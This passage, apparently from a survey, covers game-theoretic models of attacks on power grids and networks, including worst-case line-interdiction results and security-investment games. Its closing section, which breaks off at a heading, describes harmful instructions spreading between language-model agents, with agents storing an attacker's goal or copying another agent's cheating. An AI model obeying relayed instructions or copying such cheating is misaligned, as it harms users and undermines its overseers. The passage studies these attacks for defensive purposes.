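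The assumption behind the cuts can fail. Salmeron and colleagues give the example of two lines with equal reactance and limits of 10 and 100 MW. The larger line can carry 100 MW on its own. With both in service, the flows must be equal, so the smaller line limits the total to 20 MW. If customers need 100 MW, the grid sheds no load after an attack on the smaller line. The resulting cut then wrongly implies that the undamaged grid, which would shed 80 MW, sheds none.

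Salmeron and colleagues ran thousands of iterations on their test grids without finding a violation. Sundar, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems*, later explained how the cuts can rule out the best attack, and gave a version that is always valid. This version multiplies the flows by a much larger number based on the total load, which makes the bounds so loose that the search takes many more iterations. The original cuts still led to optimal attacks in their tests, so they used those for most experiments.

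### What happened on the test grids

The IEEE Reliability Test System is a published, artificial grid that engineers use to compare methods. Its one-area version has 24 buses and a total load of 2,850 MW. Salmeron and colleagues gave the attacker 6 resource units. Attacking an overhead line required 1 unit, a transformer 2, and a bus or substation 3. One of the best plans they found shed 1,373 MW, or 48% of the load. Another shed only 1,258 MW at first but more energy in total, because it damaged equipment that took longer to repair.

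They then let the attacker maximize the total energy lost until the last repair. The worst plan they found caused a loss of 557,712 MWh and suggested that two substations were worth hardening. With both substations invulnerable, the worst plan they found caused a loss of 272,160 MWh, about half as much. The heuristic behind these figures could miss worse attacks, and the 2009 method did find more damaging ones for some budgets.

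Connecting grids can make them more resilient. The two-area version of the test system joins two copies of the 24-bus grid with three links. An attacker with twice the resources usually caused less than twice the damage done to the single grid. With very small budgets, the damage more than doubled, apparently because the attacker could concentrate everything on the weak points of one copy.

For the 2009 study, Salmeron and colleagues used data on a US region to build a test grid with about 5,000 buses and a load of nearly 70,000 MW. Their method ran for at most an hour on a laptop. The result was always within 1% of the computed upper bound when the attacker maximized the energy lost until repair, but the gap averaged 6.5% when the attacker maximized the immediate loss of power.

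The two aims again led to different attacks. In the main scenario, the attack that maximized immediate loss shed about 8,400 MW at peak, or 12% of the load. The attack that maximized lost energy shed about a quarter less at peak but caused 1,095 GWh of lost energy, compared with 232 GWh for the first attack. A utility therefore has to decide which kind of loss matters more before it can identify its critical components.

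### Adding a planner who hardens the grid

A third level puts a planner before the attacker. The planner chooses which components to harden, the attacker disables others, and the operator responds. If $H$ is the set of hardened components, $X(H)$ the attacks that remain possible, and $\eta(x)$ the least load the operator must shed after attack $x$, the problem is

$$\min_{H}\ \max_{x\in X(H)}\ \eta(x).$$

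*A Robust Power Grid Defense Model Considering Load Demand and Wind Generation* (2018) lists more patrols, stronger fences and alarms as forms of protection. It also drops the assumption that the planner knows future demand and renewable output exactly. The planner in *A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (2021) instead divides the grid's control network into segments before an attacker breaks into it.

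The moves resemble those of the vaccinate, attack and protect game, but the last move is easier because the operator solves a linear program instead of an NP-complete problem. Even so, Salmeron and colleagues wrote in 2009 that nobody could yet solve the three-level problem for a grid of realistic size. They suggested that utilities draw up several affordable protection plans and use the two-level model to find the worst attack against each.

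Comparing whole plans matters because protections can be worth more together than separately, as with the two bridges in the misinformation example. Suppose three towns need 50, 48 and 20 MW, each town depends on a single line, and the attacker can disable one line. Hardening the line to the largest town reduces the worst loss only from 50 to 48 MW, but hardening the line to the second-largest town as well reduces it to 20 MW.

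### When the grid reacts before the operator

All these models assume that the operator can act before anything else fails. Real grids have automatic protection, which disconnects ("trips") an overloaded line before it is damaged. In the example with three lines to one town, losing one line leaves the other two carrying 45 MW each, above their 40 MW limits, until the operator sheds 10 MW. If automatic protection acts before the operator does, both lines trip and the town loses all 90 MW.

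Hardening the two remaining lines against attack would not have prevented this, because nobody attacked them. Raising their limits to 45 MW would have avoided the blackout. The operator could also have supplied only 80 MW from the start, which would have left enough spare capacity to lose one line. Operators call a grid N-1 secure if it can lose any one component without further failures.

Salmeron and colleagues deliberately left out cascades. They argue that an operator can often overcome a cascade's effects within hours or days, but replacing a damaged transformer may take weeks or months. In the example, the two tripped lines are probably undamaged. Once the operator reconnects them, the loss falls from 90 MW to 10 MW and stays there until someone repairs the third line. The steady-state model can therefore describe the weeks after an attack reasonably well but badly underestimate the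 loss in the first few hours.

### Attacks that induce further failures

Chio, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures*, added these automatic reactions to the game. Engineers call the attacker's usual problem N-k interdiction, because the attacker disables $k$ of $N$ components. In the new version, the $k$ failures cause a further $k'$ lines to trip before the operator can respond. If $R(x)$ is the set of lines that trip after attack $x$, and $\mathcal D$ is the least load the operator must shed, the attacker solves

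$$\max_{\sum x_{ij}=k}\ \mathcal D\big(x+R(x)\big).$$

The attacker's budget covers only the $k$ lines, but the operator has to manage without all $k+k'$.

Their basic response model works out $R(x)$ as follows:

1. Remove the attacked lines and find the separate pieces, or islands, into which the grid has split.
2. Within each island, change every generator's output by the same amount until supply equals demand.
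3. Calculate the new flows, without any load shedding.
4. Trip every line whose flow exceeds its limit.

The model goes through these steps only once, so it can miss later stages of a cascade. Suppose one of the three lines to the town has a limit of 50 MW instead of 40, and one of the weaker lines fails. The other two carry 45 MW each, so the remaining 40 MW line trips. In the model, the operator then supplies 50 MW through the last line and sheds 40 MW. In a real cascade, that line might have to carry all 90 MW before the operator acts, and trip as well.

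### Keeping the reaction out of the optimization

Chio and colleagues built the model in two ways. The integrated version includes the response in the operator's optimization problem as extra variables and constraints, which makes it slow. The decoupled version calculates the response separately. In each round, the attacker proposes $k$ lines, the response model returns the lines that trip, and the operator's program receives the combined list of attacked and tripped lines. The algorithm then adds a cut of the kind described above and looks for a better attack. Since the optimization only needs the list of tripped lines, a detailed simulator can replace the response model.

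Chio and colleagues say that this separation preserves the guarantees of the original method. Their proof shows that both versions can produce the same cuts if the response depends only on the attack. The proof does not show that the cuts remain valid upper bounds once lines start to trip, and the town example shows that they may not. The cut from the undamaged grid limits the power loss from losing one of the three lines to 30 MW, but with automatic tripping the loss is 90 MW.

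This can make the search stop too early. Suppose the grid also supplies a second town with 50 MW through a single line, and the attacker can disable one line. The computer first tries a line whose loss has no effect. The resulting cut sets an upper bound of 50 MW on the loss from attacking the second town's line and 30 MW on the loss from attacking one of the three lines. The computer then tries the second town's line, finds a loss of exactly 50 MW and stops, although disabling one of the three lines would have caused a loss of 90 MW. The losses reported for the attacks it finds are still correct within the model, but worse attacks may exist.

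### How much the induced failures add

The tests covered 18 published benchmark grids with 14 to 4,661 buses, under typical and heavy load. The attacker could disable one to eight lines. The table shows how much more load, on average, was shed under the decoupled model than under the standard one.

| Lines attacked | Typical load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161.5% more | 423.3% more |
| 8 | 24.6% more | 54.6% more |
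| Average over 1 to 8 | 60.8% more | 135.6% more |

Heavily loaded lines have less spare capacity, so a single failure is more likely to overload others. The difference narrows as $k$ grows, because the standard attacker can disable more of the important lines directly. The standard attacker needed to disable on average 1.2 more lines under typical load and 2.6 more under heavy load to cause as much damage as the attacker in the new model.

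Part of the difference would appear even if the attacker chose the same lines, since the new model also counts the damage from lines that trip. But the best targets change too. Under typical load, only about half of the standard steady-state model's targets were also among the new model's, and in 22% of cases the two sets had no line in common. With three attacked lines on a 240-bus grid, the models shared two targets, but the standard model predicted a loss of 14.5% of the load and the new one 25.1%. A planner who hardens only the standard model's targets may therefore leave unprotected a line whose loss could start a larger blackout.

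The separation made the calculation much faster. With one attacked line, the average time per bus was 9 milliseconds for the standard model, 18 for the decoupled version and 211 for the integrated one. The integrated version could not solve grids with more than 300 buses within the 30-minute limit. The decoupled and integrated versions usually agreed when both finished, except when a flow was so close to its limit that tiny numerical differences decided whether the line tripped.

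Chio and colleagues also tried a detailed simulator of generators and other equipment as the response model on a modified 240-bus grid. The load shed was about 13% higher than with the basic response model, but with two attacked lines the running time rose from 4 minutes to 1 hour and 49 minutes. The simulator could not handle attacks that split the grid, so they excluded these and tested only attacks on one or two lines.

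Power flows swing before they settle, so a line that could carry the final flow may trip during a swing. A simulator that models these swings can find failures that a steady-state calculation misses. *Dynamically induced cascading failures in power grids* (2017) found that even grids that are N-1 secure according to a steady-state calculation can suffer large cascades when the model includes the swings.

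### Attackers who cannot be everywhere at once

The standard attacker can disable any $k$ lines at once, even at opposite ends of a continent. Sundar and colleagues call an attack credible if it respects realistic limits, and they test two such limits. Under the spatial limit, the attacker picks a bus and can disable only lines within $D/2$ of it, which keeps the targets within about $D$ of each other. The same limit can also represent a storm or an earthquake, in which case the model finds the worst combination of failures that the event could cause.

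The other limit requires the disabled lines to form one connected piece of the network, which is useful when nobody knows the exact locations. To enforce this, the program requires an imaginary flow from a single entry point to reach every bus that touches a disabled line. The flow can travel only along disabled lines, so it can reach all these buses only if the lines are connected.

The table compares the damage under each limit with that from an unrestricted attacker who can attack the same number of lines. The test grids are the 24-bus system and a 240-bus system, both under heavy load.

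| Lines attacked | 24 buses: nearby lines | 24 buses: connected lines | 240 buses: nearby lines | 240 buses: connected lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 72% | 70% | 56% | 53% |
| 6 | 69% | 69% | 49% | 60% |

On the 240-bus grid, an unrestricted attacker who targets six lines causes about twice as much damage as one who can attack only lines near each other. The limits usually matter more when the attacker can target more lines, because an unrestricted attacker can hit several distant weak points at once. Damage rose quickly as Sundar and colleagues raised the spatial limit $D$ from 100 to 1,000 km.

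These results lower the estimated worst case by up to about half, while induced failures raise it by more than half on average. Chio and colleagues' attacker has no geographic limits, and Sundar and colleagues' model has no automatic tripping, so neither study tells us what a local attack could do once lines start to trip. A local attack could still cause damage far away. (A later section discusses weaker attackers more generally.)

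### Why the next failure may be far away

Soltan, Mazauric and Zussman (2014), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, studied how far the effects of a single failure can reach. On a grid model with 1,374 nodes, some failures changed the flow on a line 11 steps away by about ten times its original size, but on average, distant lines took over less of the failed line's power than nearby ones. They also proved that one failure can start a cascade in which each failure is arbitrarily far from the last, and that a tiny reduction in one line's limit can turn a harmless failure into a total blackout.

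This is a problem for defences that work like firebreaks. In the firefighter problem, protecting all of a burning node's neighbours stops the fire, but protecting everything near the first failure on a power grid may have no effect on the next one.

Cascades follow patterns that a map of the grid does not show. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, draw a different network, in which an edge from one line to another means that when the first fails, the second tends to fail as a result. They simulated all 4.2 million possible pairs of initial failures on a test grid with 2,896 branches (lines and transformers), and only 3,170 pairs led to any further failure.

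From these cascades, they estimated how many further failures each branch's failure causes on average, a reproduction number for that branch. It was zero for most branches but much larger for a few. In a six-bus example with nine lines, one line's failure caused an average of 3.78 further failures, and every other line's caused fewer than one. Cascades simulated on the influence graph had a size distribution very similar to that of the originals.

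The influence graph lets researchers use ideas from contagion models, such as looking for the components whose improvement would do most to stop cascades. But Hines and colleagues estimated the graph from pairs of failures on one grid at winter peak load. The pattern of influence may differ if demand changes or an attacker disables many lines at once.

### When losing a line helps

Unlike in the basic contagion models, removing part of a power grid can help failures spread, and a larger attack can do less damage. Soltan and colleagues proved that on some grids, losing one line causes a total blackout, while losing the same line together with some others causes no loss of supply. An attacker looking for the most damaging set of initial failures faces an NP-hard problem.

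Suppose a town needs 100 MW and has three lines with equal reactance, two with limits of 40 MW and one with a limit of 100 MW. Each normally carries about 33 MW. If one of the weak lines fails, the other two must carry equal flows, so they can supply only 80 MW and the operator sheds 20 MW. If both weak lines fail, the strong line supplies all 100 MW. Automatic protection would therefore help after the first weak line fails, because it would trip the second.

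Improving a grid can overload it through the same effect. This is known as Braess's paradox, after a similar result about road traffic. Schäfer, Pesch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids* (2022), using a laboratory grid of four machines connected in a ring by four lines. Lowering the reactance of one line drew more power through it. This reduced the load on a neighbouring line but increased it on a more distant line that was already the most heavily loaded. The researchers did not let any line fail because that would have destroyed the equipment.

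The upgrade has the same effect as adding a current that circulates around the ring, which increases the load where it runs with the existing flow and reduces it where it runs against the flow. Schäfer and colleagues used this to develop a quick test for larger grids, based on the shortest loop that contains both the upgraded line and the most heavily loaded one. In simulations, the test identified 72% to 89% of the upgrades that would increase the highest load. A planner who adds capacity to prevent blackouts therefore needs to recalculate the flows across the whole grid, although raising only a line's thermal limit does not change the normal flows.

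Operators can also exploit the effect. In the example of the town, an operator allowed to switch lines could disconnect the second weak line after losing the first and avoid shedding any load. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) survey methods for choosing which lines to switch in *Power Grid Topology Control*. They consider switching cheap because it uses circuit breakers that the grid already has. In an emergency, operators can deliberately split a grid into separate islands to keep it stable.

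## Attackers who are random, imperfect or unknown

Most of the attackers so far have known the network, seen or predicted the defence, and chosen the most damaging seeds. Real cascades often start in other ways. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) gives the WannaCry ransomware as an example of an attack with no chosen target, and the 2016 theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee as an example of a targeted one. WannaCry infected about 200,000 computers in 2017 because their operators had not installed a patch. A defender usually has to place its protections before it knows which kind of attacker it faces, and a good defence against one can be a poor defence against the other.

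### A large star and a small one

Suppose a network consists of two separate stars, one with 9 nodes and one with 5, and infection is certain to spread along every edge. The defender has one protection and the attacker has one seed. If the seed lands on a random node, the defender should always protect the hub of the larger star. The seed then infects nothing if it lands on that hub, 1 node if it lands on one of the larger star's 8 leaves, and 5 nodes if it lands anywhere in the smaller star. The expected spread is

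$$\frac{1\cdot 0+8\cdot 1+5\cdot 5}{14}\approx 2.36.$$

The surviving rate in the firefighter problem is an average of this kind, so it describes only random attacks. A strategic attacker who knows the plan seeds the smaller star and infects 5 nodes.

Against a strategic attacker, the defender should randomize. If it protects the larger hub with probability $x$ and the smaller hub otherwise, a seed on a leaf of the larger star infects $9-8x$ nodes on average, and a seed on a leaf of the smaller star infects $1+4x$. The two are equal at $x=2/3$, which limits the attacker to an average of 3.67 infected nodes, and no other plan does better. Against a random seed, however, this plan allows an expected spread of 3.60, because it leaves the larger hub unprotected a third of the time.

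A defender who plans for a random attacker but meets a strategic one loses 1.33 more nodes than necessary here, and one who makes the opposite mistake loses 1.24 more. If the defender can estimate the probability that the attacker is strategic, it should always protect the larger hub when that probability is below about 48% and randomize when it is above.

### When each node pays for its own security

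The type of attacker also affects how much security people buy for themselves. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) shows that people need not buy too little, although researchers had generally expected them to because part of the benefit goes to their neighbours.

In their model, node $i$ chooses a security level $q_i$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it is immune. An attack then hits one node and spreads through all the connected nodes that are not immune. Let $R_i$ be the probability that the infection reaches node $i$, and let $c(q_i)$ be the cost of security. If an infection costs the node 1, its payoff is

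$$u_i = 1-(1-q_i)R_i-c(q_i).$$

When the attack is random, $R_i$ depends only on the other nodes' security. Acemoglu and colleagues then separate out what node $i$ does to any other node $j$:

$$R_j = R_j^{-i}+(1-q_i)\,Q_{ji}.$$

Here $R_j^{-i}$ is the probability that the infection reaches $j$ in the network without $i$. $Q_{ji}$ is the probability that it reaches $j$ only through $i$, given that $i$ is not immune. The second term is the externality, the part of $j$'s risk that $i$ could remove.

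A node that cares only about itself raises its security until the marginal cost $c'(q_i)$ equals $R_i$. A planner who cares about everyone continues until it equals

$$R_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(1-q_j)\,Q_{ji}.$$

So each node buys too little if the other nodes' choices are fixed. But when one node buys less, its neighbours face more risk and buy more.

In one example, the network is a star with five nodes. Full security costs 0.3, and partial security costs proportionally less. If every leaf is fully secure, the infection can reach the hub only by starting there, which has a probability of 0.2, so the hub buys nothing. Each leaf then faces a risk of 0.4, from an attack on itself or on the hub, so it pays for full security. This is an equilibrium with 0.2 expected infections and total spending of 1.2. The best plan secures only the hub. It allows 0.8 expected infections but costs only 0.3, which lowers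 the total loss from 1.4 to 1.1. In the equilibrium, the hub underinvests and the leaves overinvest, so the network has fewer infections than is optimal but spends too much to prevent them.

Acemoglu and colleagues give a similar star, with 0.16 expected infections in equilibrium and 0.64 under the best plan. But under the cost function they print, a leaf would do better by cutting its security from 100% to about 45%, so the choices they list are not an equilibrium. The simpler prices above produce the effect without this problem.

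They also prove that the usual expectation holds under certain conditions. The cost of security must rise steeply enough that $c'(q)(1-q)$ increases with $q$. A node that faces more risk then buys more security, but not enough to bring its own probability of infection below its earlier level. If the network is also a tree, or a random network in which all nodes have equivalent positions, the equilibrium has at least as many expected infections as the best plan.

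### Pushing the attack onto someone else

A strategic attacker gives each node another reason to buy security, because doing so can divert the attack to someone else, as it did for the leaves in Cerdeiro and colleagues' star. In the second version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the attacker sees everyone's security level and then chooses the probability of attacking each node. Targeting particular nodes precisely costs the attacker more than spreading the probability evenly.

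In an example with two linked nodes, the marginal cost of security is $q/(2(1-q))$, and the best plan gives each node a security level of 0.63. Each node chooses 0.59, which is too low, if the attack is random, and more than 0.63 if the attacker is strategic. Acemoglu and colleagues report 0.66 for the strategic case, but they print two different costs for the attacker, and solving their equations with either one gives 0.70 or slightly more.

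How far the nodes overinvest depends on how easily the attacker can change its aim. If precise targeting is very difficult, the attack is almost random and the nodes underinvest again. If it takes no effort, there may be no stable outcome. For example, with two separate nodes, the attacker always hits the less secure one, so each wants to be slightly more secure than the other. But once one is clearly ahead, it can save money by investing less.

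### When security cannot stop the spread

De Witte and colleagues asked the same question about a different kind of contagion. Each of $n$ nodes owns a confidential document, and copies of it pass along each link with probability $p$. The attacker then tries to break into one node and steal everything stored there. Security makes the break-in less likely to succeed, but it doesn't protect the copies that a node's contacts already hold. A node with full security can therefore still lose its document through another node, whereas it would be safe in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

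Let $D$ be the average number of documents a node holds. The cost of security is $\alpha q^2/2$ for each node, and attacking a node with probability $a$ costs the attacker $\omega a^2/2$. De Witte and colleagues solve the game for networks that look the same from every node, such as rings:

$$q_{\text{random}}=\frac{1}{\alpha n},\qquad q_{\text{strategic}}=\frac{(n-D)D+\omega}{(n-D)D+\alpha n\omega},\qquad q_{\text{best}}=\frac{D}{\alpha n}.$$

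The first two are the levels that nodes choose for themselves under each kind of attack, and the last is the level that would be best for the group. For a ring of five nodes with $\alpha=\omega=1$, the formulas give the following values.

| Sharing probability $p$ | Chosen under random attack | Chosen under strategic attack | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

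Under random attack, the nodes always underinvest. A node can't protect copies of its document held elsewhere, so it invests only in protecting its own machine. Under strategic attack, the nodes overinvest when sharing is rare and underinvest when it is common, switching at a sharing probability of about $p=0.57$ on this ring. Diverting the attacker to a neighbour helps a node less when the neighbour is more likely to have its document. In denser networks, the switch happens at a lower sharing probability.

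In both models, a strategic attacker makes people spend more on security. The models differ on whether random attacks can cause overinvestment, because one node's security reduces another's need for it only in the first model.

In these uniform networks, the best level of security for the group is the same under both kinds of attack, because a strategic attacker gains nothing by choosing its target when every node is equally valuable and equally secure. A central planner who assumes the wrong kind of attacker therefore loses nothing, unlike the defender of the two unequal stars, who has only one protection and cannot divide it between them.

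### An attacker who knows the network better

A defender may also be wrong about the network. In the contest for local leaders in Afghanistan, the basic model gave both sides a complete map of who influences whom. Foreign troops are unlikely to have one, while local insurgents may. Tsai and colleagues studied this imbalance as a Bayesian game, in which a player is uncertain about some fact and assigns a probability to each possibility. Here the attacker knows the true graph, and the defender knows only a list of possible graphs $G_1, G_2, \dots$ with probabilities $P_1, P_2, \dots$ Each possible graph is called a type. If the defender chooses the set $D$ and the attacker would choose $A_t$ on graph $G_t$, the expected number of leaders lost is

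$$\sum_t P_t\,\sigma_t(A_t\mid D),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the expected spread on $G_t$. The defender looks for the mixed strategy that minimizes this loss when the attacker chooses the best reply for each graph.

In principle, a defender can lose badly by being wrong about a single edge. Suppose the defender doesn't know whether an insurgent's likely seed influences a leader with a thousand followers. If it assumes there is no link and sends its only team elsewhere, it could lose all thousand followers. *Security Games for Controlling Contagion Under Asymmetric Information* (2013), a draft of this research, proves that the loss from ignoring such uncertainty has no upper limit. It also proves that calculating how much one extra edge changes the expected spread is #P-hard.

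The number of types is another obstacle. Six uncertain edges already give 64 possible graphs, and the double-oracle method has to find an attacker's best response for each one in every round. To reduce this work, the researchers picked a few types at random, solved the game as if no others existed, and tested the resulting strategy against all the types.

Most of the test graphs had 40 nodes, and each side had two sources. In one set of tests, the defender was unsure about up to 6 edges. In another, it did not know who the most influential people were, and there were up to 40 types, each with four extra edges at three randomly chosen nodes. The researchers averaged the results over 20 trials. They found best responses by trying every pair of sources, but estimated the payoffs with the quick LSMI method.

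On scale-free graphs and small-world graphs (where most links are local but a few connect distant parts), a strategy based on one or two types did almost as well as the optimum for all 64 types. The simpler strategy did worst on graphs made of dense communities when the defender did not know who was influential. It still came within 10% of the optimum there, partly because even the optimal strategy beat a random choice of nodes by only about 10%. Tsai and colleagues' slides for the finished paper report the same pattern in more than 200 variations, including real social networks from Indian villages with 80 to 100 people.

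The shortcut works because the possible graphs have a lot in common. Tsai and colleagues found that the best strategies for individual graphs shared a core of nodes with the best strategy for the whole list. They also built a counterexample from several equal communities, with the influential person in a different community in each type. The best strategy for one type is then the worst for all the others, and planning for a single type can be arbitrarily bad.

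So the experiments suggest that a defender can ignore small gaps in a map that is mostly right. They did not test a defender who has the wrong list of possible graphs or whose map is missing whole communities. They also did not test attackers who make mistakes, because the attacker always chose its best reply.

### Attackers who make mistakes

The usual way to model an imperfect attacker is quantal response, which makes better options more likely but not certain. If option $j$ gives the attacker an expected payoff $U_j$ under the defender's strategy, the attacker chooses it with probability

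$$\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how rational the attacker is. At $\lambda=0$ the attacker chooses completely at random, and as $\lambda$ grows its behavior approaches a best response. If one seed would infect two more nodes than another, an attacker with $\lambda=0.5$ is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

The best defence changes because the defender must weigh every seed by its probability, instead of considering only the most damaging ones. In the example of the large and small stars, the best defence against an attacker with $\lambda=0.5$ is to protect the larger hub about 77% of the time. The table gives the expected number of infected nodes.

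| Chance of protecting the larger hub | Random attacker | Quantal attacker, $\lambda=0.5$ | Strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.36 | 4.23 | 5.00 |
| 77% | 3.21 | 3.42 | 4.08 |
| 67% | 3.60 | 3.61 | 3.67 |

A plan that models the attacker's mistakes correctly loses 3.42 instead of 3.61, a modest gain. If the attacker turns out to be strategic, the same plan loses 4.08 instead of 3.67.

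The formula is hard to use in larger cascade games. An attacker with several seeds chooses among sets of nodes, so the denominator may have too many terms to calculate, and each term requires an estimate of expected spread. The formula also treats every option as separate, so if a network contains eight nearly identical leaves, a noisy attacker is eight times as likely to hit one of them as to hit a single leaf of the same value.

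In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) tested how much a defender risks by getting $\lambda$ wrong. In their game, a company hides decoys among 8 or 16 devices with real software vulnerabilities. An attacker picks one device, and the attack does not spread. They compared plans for a quantal attacker with the standard plan for a perfectly rational one, using six assumed and six true values of $\lambda$ in each of four games. The quantal plan did better in all 144 comparisons, even when the assumed value was far from the true one.

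The margins in the main game were small, between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a payoff of about −77. Most of the difference came from ties. The standard plan made five devices equally attractive to the attacker and assumed that it would pick one that suited the defender, for a payoff of −76.92. A quantal attacker splits its choices evenly between the five, which gave the defender about −77.4. In a game based on an older system for scoring vulnerabilities, the same optimism cost about 17 points. (A separate test of 25 parameter settings reports gains of 46% to 175%, but it rescales the payoffs each time, so these figures are not comparable with the margins above.)

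This advantage would largely disappear in the basic cascade game. That game is zero-sum, unlike the one Rahman and colleagues study, so ties do not matter and the defender can gain only from the attacker's actual mistakes.

They also tested one quantal plan against attackers who do not follow the formula. It did better than the standard plan when the attacker's errors followed a different distribution and when the attacker settled for any nearly optimal target. It did 0.12 to 0.24 points worse against attackers who concentrated on a single best target.

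### Evidence from systems in use

Security agencies have used these ideas to plan patrols. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013), in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, describe PROTECT, which schedules patrols in the port of Boston and models the attacker with quantal response. The Coast Guard judged it a success and began to evaluate it in New York. This is evidence that a patrol force found the schedules usable, but it doesn't show how real attackers choose targets. Attacks on ports are too rare to provide that data quickly.

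The evidence on behaviour comes from experiments in which people play the attacker. The survey *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that defenders did better when they modelled attackers as imperfectly rational, whether the attackers were novices or security experts. It also describes a large field trial of TRUSTS, a system that schedules patrols on the Los Angeles metro.

None of these systems involves a cascade, because an attack on one place does not spread to the next. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) lists the main deployments as dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, fare inspections on the metro and Coast Guard patrols in Boston. In each, the defender decides where to send people. Attackers may make different mistakes when they have to predict a cascade, because the most damaging seed is much harder to recognize than the most valuable building.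 For example, an attacker who picks the best-connected nodes makes a systematic error that a single value of $\lambda$ does not describe.

### Attackers who know less than the defender fears

Even a perfectly rational attacker may have poor information. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, study an intruder who is already inside a computer network and moves towards a critical target. The defender places a fixed number of perfect detectors without knowing where the intruder is. The intruder can take only a random number of steps before the defender's next round of checks, so it prefers short routes. In their tests, it has a 44% chance of completing a two-step route and a 13% chance of completing a five-step route.

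They compute the best detector placement against three kinds of intruder. One sees exactly where the detectors are. Another doesn't know where they are and considers every placement equally likely. The third has a belief about where they are, drawn from some distribution. The defender knows this distribution because it has planted misleading clues.

In a small example, an intruder succeeds with probability 0.8 on either of two short routes and 0.35 on a long one. The defender has one detector. An intruder who sees the detector takes a short route without one, so the chance of success is 0.8 wherever the detector is. A defender planning for the worst case therefore has no reason to prefer putting the detector on a short route over the long one. But if the defender knows that the intruder's beliefs will lead to a particular short route, a detector there stops the intruder completely.

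On real systems, the difference depended on the layout. The attack graph for the MiR100, a mobile industrial robot, has 16 nodes and a few bottlenecks that most routes must pass through, and all three calculations chose the same placements. The graph for Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application, has 33 nodes and four largely independent lines of attack, with no single bottleneck. There the placements differed, and the defence for a fully informed intruder did worse than the tailored one when the intruder acted on uncertain beliefs. Both defences did far better than guarding the shortest route. With five detectors, the optimized defence cut the intruder's chance of success to 0.09, compared with 0.275 for guarding the shortest route.

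"Worse" here means a missed opportunity. Kouam and Rass prove that, because the game is zero-sum, an intruder with false beliefs can never do better against the cautious defence than one who sees everything. The tailored defence does not have this guarantee if the intruder discovers that the clues were false.

Part of the loss also comes from their restriction to fixed placements, which they consider easier for companies to implement. In the small example, a defender who tosses a coin to choose between the two short routes reduces the intruder's chance to 0.4, even if the intruder knows about the coin. That is half the worst-case figure for a fixed detector, and the defender needs no theory about what the intruder believes. However, the model describes an intruder following a route, not a full cascade.

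### Planning for the worst or for the likely

In a zero-sum game, a worst-case plan has a guarantee that a plan based on a model of the attacker lacks. In the example of the unequal stars, the defender who randomizes loses at most 3.67 nodes on average to anyone who doesn't see the result of the draw, and mistakes by the attacker can only reduce that loss. A plan based on past behaviour leaves gaps where nobody has attacked yet, and a strategic attacker will look for them. There are also few serious attacks to learn from, so any estimate of $\lambda$ for a real cascade attacker would be little more than a guess.

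Modelling the attacker is useful because a cautious plan loses more than necessary whenever the feared attacker does not appear. Against random failures, the cautious plan for the two stars loses 3.60 nodes instead of 2.36, about 50% more. When the game is not zero-sum, assuming a perfectly rational attacker may not even be cautious. In one of Rahman and colleagues' games, the defender's best achievable payoff was −48.94 against a perfectly rational attacker but −51.19 against a moderately confused one, who sometimes chose targets that were worse for both sides.

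The best defence depends mostly on whether the attacker can see it and respond to it. Malware that tries addresses at random will not seek out a gap, however large, so the defender can safely plan for the average attack. A group that studies its target for months will find the gap, so past attacks are a poor guide to what it will do. For attackers between these extremes, the defender can calculate one plan for random attacks and one for an attacker who responds to the defence, then test each plan against both attackers. If a few bottlenecks dominate the network, as on the MiR100, the two plans may be identical, in which case the defender doesn't need to know which kind of attacker it faces.

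If the plans differ, the defender can narrow the range of attackers without predicting their exact actions. The geographic limits on grid attackers did this by ruling out attacks that nobody could carry out. MATCH, which Rahman and colleagues describe as an alternative to their own method, instead limits the damage when the attacker deviates from its best response. It can do better than quantal response when the estimate of $\lambda$ is poor.

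A defender can also set a limit on its worst-case loss and then choose the best plan within that limit for the attacker it expects. Suppose the defender of the two stars expects random failures but refuses to lose more than 4.2 nodes on average to a strategic attacker. It should then protect the larger hub 80% of the time, which reduces the expected loss to a random failure from 3.60 to 3.10.

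## How compromise spreads among language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to read messages and files, choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a web browser. When one agent's output becomes another's input, a harmful instruction can pass from the first to the second without anyone breaking into either machine.

In most of the earlier cases, researchers had to assume how likely a cascade was to cross an edge. With agents, they can measure this by running the same agent thousands of times from the same starting point, so the experiments also test the cascade models.

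### Nodes, edges and infections

A node is one session, meaning one running copy of an agent with its own instructions, conversation and memory. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats each session as a separate node because the infection is in the text the agent is working from, not in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. One session can therefore be infected while another session of the same model is not. Wiping a session's text removes the infection but leaves the session as vulnerable as before.

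An edge is any route by which text from one agent reaches another, such as a message, a shared file or a website that both can write to. Some edges exist by accident. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found one in which two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over a default network.

Studies define infection differently. It can mean that an agent adopts a wrong answer, stores an attacker's goal in its memory, or copies another agent's cheating. The rates below are therefore not directly comparable.

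### One stubborn agent

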